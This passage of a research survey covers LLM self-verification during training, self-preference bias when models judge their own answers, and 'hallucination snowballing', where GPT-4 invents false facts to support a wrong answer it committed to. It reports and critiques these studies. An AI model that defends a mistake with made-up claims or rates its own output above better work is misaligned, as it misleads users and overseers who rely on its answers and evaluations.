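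The gap can also shrink without the model becoming more lenient. With the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, then to 96.4%, if each verdict is independent of the last and training reproduces the filtered answers perfectly. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15 and then to 6.4 because fewer errors remain.

If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model writes only answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier has nothing left to reject, so accuracy stays at 75%. The gap is zero, even though the verifier's standard has not changed.

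Real models probably make both kinds of misjudgement, but some evidence suggests that the same errors keep getting through. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of a model's k answers to a question was right. Over the rounds, this rate rose when k was small but fell when k was large, which means that the model had stopped producing some of its rarer right answers. The researchers suggest that the model may have failed to recognise these as right and settled on wrong answers instead. Such a model would gain little from checking its work again in the same way.

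### A mathematical model of the gap during training

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with a pair of equations. They measure uncertainty, which is higher when a model gives its own answer a lower probability. Uₛ is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, and Uᵥ is that of the answers it selects after scoring several attempts. The difference between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, is the solver–verifier gap. Sun and colleagues assume that this gap drives the improvement in both:

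dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. They assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones and the gap closes. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k)e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, and it levels off at b/k, which need not be zero.

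For example, suppose Uₛ starts at 1.0 and Uᵥ at 0.6, b/k is 0.1, and α is twice β. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as Uₛ falls to 0.4 and Uᵥ to 0.3. If the initial gap were larger, Uₛ would fall further in total, so under this theory, a model's initial advantage in checking limits how much it can teach itself.

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on small Phi and Llama models. Over ten passes through the training data, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 73.4% to 87.7% on GSM8K and from 30.3% to 43.9% on MATH. The theory's predicted curve, once fitted, explained over 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty.

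This supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it, since many processes that level off follow a similar curve. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism needs more study. Uᵥ is also a doubtful measure of checking. The procedure discards answers with low scores, then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty, adjusted for length. This would tend to make Uᵥ lower than Uₛ even if the scores were useless. The selected answers were usually more accurate than ordinary ones, but some of that advantage may come from choosing the answers the model was most confident in rather than from checking them.

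The researchers also tried replacing some of the selected answers with 3,000 from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Averaged over three schedules for introducing them, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy on MATH from 49.2% to 51.4% but lowered it on GSM8K from 87.0% to 85.8%. The outside answers seem to have helped only where they were more accurate than those the small model had selected, which they were not on GSM8K.

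### Measuring critique as well as verification

A score can improve a set of answers without any account of what is wrong with them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compared verification with critique using three quantities:

- G, the average quality of the generator's answers
- D, the quality of the answer that the model's discriminator, its scoring component, ranks best out of N
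- C, the quality of the best answer out of N when the ranking depends on how serious a flaw the model's critiques identify

The difference between D and G is close to Song and colleagues' gap, except that only the top answer is kept. If D is higher than C, the model is better at recognizing a bad answer than at explaining why it is bad.

The comparison between D and C favoured C, because people checked whether the critiques were valid while D relied on the model's own scores. On simple tasks, C came out ahead of D. The researchers then replaced the human check with a model that predicted how helpful people would find each critique, and counted an answer as poor if its critique scored as very helpful. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model now has to recognise a good critique as well as write one. The researchers expected the two versions of C to agree in very large models, which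 should easily learn what people consider helpful.

### Whether checking really is easier

Formal proofs are the clearest case where checking is easier. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof has to follow fixed rules that a program can check. Finding a proof may take years, while checking it takes only computer time. Because the program accepts no invalid proofs, a model can fail thousands of times and still succeed with one valid proof. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Since the program does the checking, the success of this method doesn't show that the model is a good critic. Models are less reliable when they themselves check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, as they did for Kong and colleagues.

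A task can also be easier to check than to solve in principle, but still be hard for a given model to check. In Sudoku, checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, whereas solving a large grid can take an enormous amount of computation. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72B Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing.

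The researchers suggest that the smaller models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked sudoku. They did not test this. If they are right, a model's ability to check answers depends partly on having seen that kind of checking before, which would support the idea that tutoring dialogues teach models to recognise mistakes.

Checking may offer no advantage on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and filtering their answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question usually also lacks the knowledge to check an answer to it.

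Checking is also difficult when there is no agreed way to do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, one researcher rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both scores. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models were all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

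With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points for each model, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure also depends on how Baig and colleagues calculated it. They estimated it by combining scores from other researchers, none of whom had discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference counted. Agreement was 83% when calculated from only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The benchmark's pairs are also unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and the experts' favourite may not be the proposal that would lead to the best research.

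Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs. It was also the only model that consistently improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

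The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have made them harder for models to judge than a random sample would have been. Before any researcher saw the proposals, Opus 4.6 graded a much larger set and discarded those it considered weaker, so the remaining flaws would tend to be ones that a model misses.

*TASTE* tests only judging, so it can't show whether judging is harder than producing. Evidence about how well models produce research ideas is mixed. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. Unlike the models judging proposals in *TASTE*, these models could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment.

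In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models no such feedback. They asked six models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared over 90,000 of the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far short on specific approaches. The test is demanding and slightly odd, since a good idea may be one that nobody published.

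Measuring the gap for research ideas would require the same model to generate and judge them. It could write a set of proposals and pick the ones it rated best. Researchers who did not know its picks could then score the whole set. If the picks scored no higher than the rest, the model would have gained nothing by checking its own work.

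## Self-preference when models act as judges

When a model judges answers from several sources, for instance to rank chat assistants or choose training examples, some of those answers may be its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over an equally good output from another source. A judge that chooses its own answers 80% of the time shows no self-preference if they are better 80% of the time.

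Two other tendencies are easy to mistake for self-preference. A judge may favour answers from its whole model family, as when one Qwen model favours another's. It may also favour wording that it can easily predict. This can cause self-preference, because a model's own wording is usually predictable to it, but it would also benefit other writers with a similar style.

In most of the experiments below, the judge isn't told who wrote the answers, so they test the effect of actual authorship rather than stated authorship. They also test only how a model scores finished answers or chooses between them, and a model could judge fairly and still resist corrections to its own draft.

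### Recognising and favouring one's own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written.

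The researchers asked every question twice, with the summaries in both orders, and averaged the results because the order affected the models' answers. Reversing it changed Llama 2's preference in 89% of cases and even GPT-4's in 25%.

GPT-4 identified its own summary from a pair with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did much worse when it saw one summary at a time, because it denied writing almost all of them, including its own.

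All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 100%. If the two models had agreed about which summaries were better, the scores would have added up to 100%, so both must have preferred their own summaries for some of the same articles. This is evidence that the judges really differ, though the difference could be one of taste.

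The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

Panickssery and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. But the training taught a model to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was its own, and the question about quality had almost the same form. The model may have answered the quality question the way it had been trained to answer the first one, in which case the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary judge decides. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not control for the actual quality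 of the summaries.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

To find out whether a judge's votes for itself are deserved, researchers need a separate standard of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used answer keys and program tests where these existed, and other models' verdicts elsewhere. For each question, the judge compares its own answer with a reference answer from another model. Three quantities describe the result:

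- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it gives to its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's total support for itself is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP, and the support it deserves is Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives

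bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term counts the votes that the judge gives itself undeservedly, and the second counts the votes that it deserves but withholds.

Suppose Acc is 0.7, LSP is 0.8 and ILSP is 0.5. Undeserved votes are then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and withheld votes are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The net bias is only 0.01, even though the judge chooses its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse.

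*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) reports a similar result for GPT-4. It compares GPT-4's choices with people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them. People preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118. Acc is 0.876, LSP is 0.945, ILSP is 0.576, and the net bias is 0.02.

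Wataoka and colleagues report a bias of 0.52 for the same votes. This is the difference between how often GPT-4 agreed with people when they preferred its answer (94.5%) and when they preferred the other answer (42.5%). Overall, GPT-4 matched the human choice in 88.0% of pairs, while a judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would have matched it in 87.6%. The small net bias therefore does not mean that GPT-4 was a discerning judge of its own answers.

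ILSP measures how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had already measured this on tasks with checkable answers, under the name harmful self-preference. However, a high ILSP is not enough to show self-preference either. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better and picks at random will have an ILSP of 0.5, regardless of who wrote the answers. This is a serious problem because the questions on which a judge gave the worse answer are likely to be ones it finds hard to judge.

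### A control for hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how the judge treats somebody else's inferior answer to the same question:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than the reference answer.
2. Find another model whose answer to that question is also worse than the reference answer.
3. Have the judge choose between this substitute and the reference, in both orders.
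4. Subtract the judge's support for the substitute from its support for its own answer.

If the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 60% and the substitute 55%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The researchers averaged this excess over each question's substitutes, then over all questions.

They applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The table gives some of the results. MMLU is the multiple-choice test described earlier, MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems, and AlpacaEval is a set of everyday requests.

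| Task | Judge | ILSP (%) | Excess over substitutes (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 | 173 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 | 66 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
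| Translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 3.1 | 690 |
| CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4 | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

On MATH-500, the excess was negative for seven of the eleven judges. On MMLU, it grew steadily with model size among the Qwen models, and in the larger ones it was too big to be chance. But the larger models made few mistakes, so their figures come from few questions.

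Asking the judge to reason before voting reduced the excess for all five judges tested this way on MMLU, but increased it for three of the five on MATH-500.

### Whether the substitutes are fair

The control assumes that the substitute is as bad as the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues ensured only that both were worse than the same reference, so one could still be worse than the other.

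This could explain the negative values for GPT-4. The substitute summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. If their summaries were better than GPT-4's but still worse than the reference, GPT-4 would have been right to give them more support. The negative values are good evidence that GPT-4 did not favor its own summaries regardless of quality, but weaker evidence that it judged them unusually harshly.

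For the larger Qwen models, the excess could instead look larger than it is. Many of the models that fail the same question as Qwen2.5 72B are smaller, and their wrong answers may be easier to recognize.

A judge that gets a question wrong also tends to rate its wrong answer as correct. If it chose option C on a multiple-choice question, it will probably rate another model's argument for C above an argument for B. It would then favour its own answer because it agrees with it, not because it wrote it.

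The researchers tested both possibilities by restricting the substitutes. The next table gives the average excess across MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of programming tasks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer only | Two models closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
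| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

All three judges still showed a clear excess when the substitutes had to give the same wrong answer, so agreement with the answer cannot be the whole explanation. The excess shrank considerably when the substitutes were limited to models of similar accuracy, and for two of the three judges it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold under every way of choosing substitutes. That seems right for the large drop in measured self-preference, but how much remains is less certain, even for the judges with the strongest results.

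The other checks are reassuring about the method overall. The judges' overall win rates closely matched those of their substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. Substitutes from the judge's own family could have hidden some self-preference if the judge favoured them too, but leaving them out made little difference.

### Using outside judges as the standard

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models as the standard: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their self-preference score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that the outside models award to those answers. To check the standard, they asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers. The people and the outside models chose the same answer in 74% of pairs, and the stronger model's overall win rate was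 63% with the people judging and 66% with the outside models.

A judge that looks biased can turn out not to favor itself when measured against the standard. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The outside models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

Small models appeared far more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a bias score of 41.7 points when its answers were compared with those from Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges.

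Applying Roytburg and colleagues' control to the same data reverses the order. The excess was −0.2 points for the 0.5B model, 9.2 for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. The two results are compatible because Chen, Wang and colleagues' score measures net bias, which is high for a weak judge that guesses. Suppose a model's answers are better than the reference only 5% of the time, and it chooses between them at random. It picks its own answer in 50% of comparisons when it should pick it in 5%, so its score is 45 points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

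The table shows how much the choice of measure matters, with all values in percentage points.

| Judge | Net bias | ILSP | Difference in agreement rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented judge above | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena | 2 | 58 | 52 |
| The judge that tosses a coin | 45 | 50 | 0 |

The last column shows Wataoka and colleagues' measure. It is correctly zero for the coin-tossing judge, but it would be high for a judge that prefers long answers and writes them itself, even if that judge favored everyone else's long answers equally.

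On the outside-judge score, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B overrated its own answers by 4.8 points and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, by 0.6, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B. These differences are small for a sample of 500 requests.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as outside judges to score, from 0 to 10, the answers of 20 other models to 100 requests. They kept only pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then showed each model being tested as a judge its pairs in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took similar pairs written by two other models, picked one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target in both orders.

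LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, so it favoured other models by 22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero. One of the three, Llama 3.2 3B, rarely chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped, so its score doesn't show that it judged fairly.

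Subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of order. Yang and colleagues hold that it also removes general preferences for a style. But either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge's preferences for particular styles average out of the baseline, and subtracting it does not remove them. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would still appear to favour itself. Ruling this out requires comparing how different judges treat the same answers.

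The researchers also had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average in the models where it had been strong.

### Favouring one's own family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares several judges on the same answers, using four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so any effect is a preference for other models in the judge's family rather than self-preference.

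Awuni and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing the support each family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support they received from the other three judges. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen look strongly biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi look neutral, at −0.4, but these figures largely reflect the fact that Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's were the worst.

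| Answers from | Support from own family's judge (%) | Average support from other judges (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

The lift for Llama differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding. All four families did better when the judge was a model from the same family. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on some of the same pairs, so it probably does not come from differences in quality that the other judges missed. But the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so this check could miss small differences.

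The judges were unreliable. Changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues scored those comparisons as ties. This keeps a fixed preference for the first answer from being mistaken for family preference, but it may also hide some real family preference.

A similar analysis found that models had a much weaker preference for their own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, academic papers and films. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to all the judges and how readily each judge chose model-written text, Żatuchin found a 1.9-point advantage for a judge's own text (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

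The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If researchers had tested only GPT-4 and compared it with people, they could easily have mistaken this for self-preference.

Żatuchin estimates that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an own-text advantage of 5 points, but it could have missed a smaller one. It also could not properly test whether models prefer text from their own family, because only two of the models came from the same company. The result is compatible with a family lift of 3 to 8 points on open-ended answers, which can differ in content as well as wording. The human and model descriptions in this experiment drew on the same facts.

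Detailed marking instructions may also reduce self-preference. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports scores from two newer models that marked answers with a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's 0.886, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.6 Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both judges rated Claude's answers slightly higher, and Claude did so by the smaller margin, so neither shows a noticeable preference for its own. But with only one model from each family, the comparison cannot separate self-preference from other differences between the two judges.

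### Why a judge might favour its own answers

Researchers have proposed that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, because the wording is predictable to them, or because they are uncertain which answer is better. More than one of these explanations could be correct.

Besides the training experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. Chae and colleagues' story-ingredient experiment also found that labels affect scores. But a judge given labels doesn't have to recognise its own text, so these results show that recognition could produce a preference, not that judges recognise their own text without a label. Żatuchin cites two studies that found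 no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked nine open models, acting as judges, whether they had written each answer. Self-preference was stronger for answers a judge claimed as its own than for those it did not, especially on programming problems. It is unclear which causes which, because a judge may be more likely to claim an answer it already thinks is good.

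**Likelihood.** Researchers usually measure how predictable a text is by its perplexity. For a text of n tokens this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ ln p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁))

A text's perplexity is lower when the model gives its tokens higher probabilities. A perplexity of 2, for example, means an average probability of 0.5 (the geometric mean). Models tend to give their own text a low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured answers with lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges treated their own answers much like anyone else's. This is the best evidence that judges prefer familiar wording and not their own authorship as such. But the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because they had no access to its probabilities.

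Family preference may have the same cause. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, answers had a perplexity of about 2 for judges from the same family and about 4 for other judges. Controlling for likelihood reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The researchers warn against reading this as the share caused by likelihood, since a third factor could make answers from the same family both more predictable and more appealing.

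Rewording the answers has also reduced self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The bias of the base model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B model's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The researchers compared the texts before and after and found little change in meaning. However, rewriting may also have removed real differences in clarity, which would have changed the judges' task as well as making it fairer.

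Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having models choose from prewritten sentences. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two scores. The remaining advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, so the result depends partly on excluding them.

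About half the time, a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection, compared with 10% by chance. These recognisable patterns were evidently not enough to make the judges favour their own selections, at least on this task.

Predictability does not fully explain why judges favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues sorted answers by how predictable each judge found them. Among the most predictable quarter, where familiarity should make little difference, judges still favoured their own answers to programming problems, with a self-preference score of 1.48, where 1 means none. On medical questions the score was 1.03, which is hardly any.

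A judge that cannot tell which answer is better will sometimes choose its own inferior answer by chance. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that these errors account for most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference. They would also explain why ILSP is often near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

The researchers looked for further support in the entropy of the votes, a measure of uncertainty:

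H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to one of the two answers. Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5, and 0 when the judge is certain. On questions a judge had answered badly, its average entropy was similar whether it was voting on its own answer or a substitute, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This suggests that the uncertainty comes mainly from the question rather than from the judge seeing its own answer.

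Equal entropy on a judge's own answers and another model's does not rule out self-preference, because entropy does not measure which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and another model's wrong answer 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, even though it favours its own.

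## The same error in the model's own turn and in the user's turn

Judges compare finished answers, but a model that makes a mistake partway through its own answer has to notice it while still writing, or the rest of the answer will depend on it. Researchers found in 2023 that models often built on mistakes they could recognise when asked about them separately.

### How models build on their own mistakes

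In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. Both statements are false (the product is 9685). When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered that it is not. They call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to a wrong answer and then supports it with false claims it would not otherwise make.

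Each of the three test sets had 500 yes/no questions. In the first, the question was whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, it was whether a list of 12 flights among 14 cities connected two of those cities, and it never did. A model that answered wrongly and then explained its answer had to invent factors, a senator's biography or a flight.

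ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answered 60% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4 83%. Both nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. The researchers argue that a model cannot solve such problems in the single step that produces its first word, and that the rest of its answer then has to fit that word. When they showed each model its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

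A model that tended to answer "No" would also have done well on these follow-up questions, because each false claim called for at least one "No". This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, since the models' mistakes about senators and flights came from answering "Yes". Answering a question about one isolated claim is also easier than finding that claim in a full answer. The result shows that the models could have avoided many of these mistakes, but not that they treated the claims differently because the claims were their own.

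Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still recognised 55 of its 58 remaining mistakes when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct solution. Later experiments took up this idea.

Snowballing also appears in newer, smaller models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often Qwen3 models made an unsupported factual claim straight after another unsupported claim and straight after a supported one. The ratio of the two rates rose with model size, from 1.28 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.85 at 8 billion. Some of the effect arises because a model that doesn't know a topic will make several unsupported claims about it. Counting only answers that contained both kinds of claim reduced the ratios to 1.08 and 1.71.

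### Planting one error in two places

Long answers give a model many chances to go wrong. Tsui points out that if every step has at least a probability ε of containing an error, the chance that all n steps are correct is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has an error probability ε of 1%, a 100-step answer has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. A long answer with mistakes can still end correctly, but only if the model recovers from them.

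Natural mistakes are a poor basis for comparing models, because each model makes different ones and strong models make few. Tsui therefore gave every model the same planted errors in two conditions. In the user-turn condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong solution, and the model replies. In the own-turn condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the assistant's turn begins with the same wrong solution. That turn has no end-of-turn marker, so the model continues from the error.

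The errors come from three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as "C" for the letter after A |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | One wrong step in a school word problem, leading to a wrong answer |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A complete wrong solution to a competition problem |

A simple program generated the SCLI5 errors. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 rewrote correct solutions to include one misreading of the problem, one bad plan or one slip in execution. The PRM800K-SC errors are the most realistic, because a version of GPT-4 actually made them. In one problem, the task is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table with each party together. The planted solution counts 60 ways to order each group of five instead of 120, so it reaches 7,200 instead of 28,800.

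A reply counts as a success if it reaches the right final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged this, and on a sample of 238 replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both agreed with its verdict 95% of the time. The self-correction blind spot is then

blind spot = 1 − (success on own-turn errors ÷ success on user-turn errors)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both conditions, and 1 means it never succeeds on errors in its own turn. The value is negative if the model does better when the error is in its own turn.

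### How large the blind spot was

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models from 2024 and 2025, none of which was run as a reasoning model. The table shows success rates in per cent for some of these models and the averages for all 14.

| Error in the model's own turn | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.6 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.0 | 58.0 | 15.4 |
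| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5 | 39.9 | 47.5 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Average of all 14 | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| **Error in the user's turn** (average of all 14) | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Correction rates varied enormously around the average. Llama 4 Scout corrected nearly all the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 32B corrected one out of 286. Not knowing the alphabet is very unlikely to explain this gap. Some models may just have ended their turn, since "The answer is C." already looks like a complete reply. A model that stops there gets the same score as one that considers the answer and accepts it.

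On PRM800K-SC, raising the output limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed most results by a few points at most. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3. Its success rate on user-turn errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, while its rate on own-turn errors rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%, so the shorter limit had understated its blind spot.

The blind spot also appeared in closed models and outside mathematics. The next table includes two closed models, as well as two reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Llama models on 600,000 worked answers containing corrections.

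| Blind spot | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.157 | 0.629 | 0.789 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.572 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.829 | 0.971 | 0.889 |
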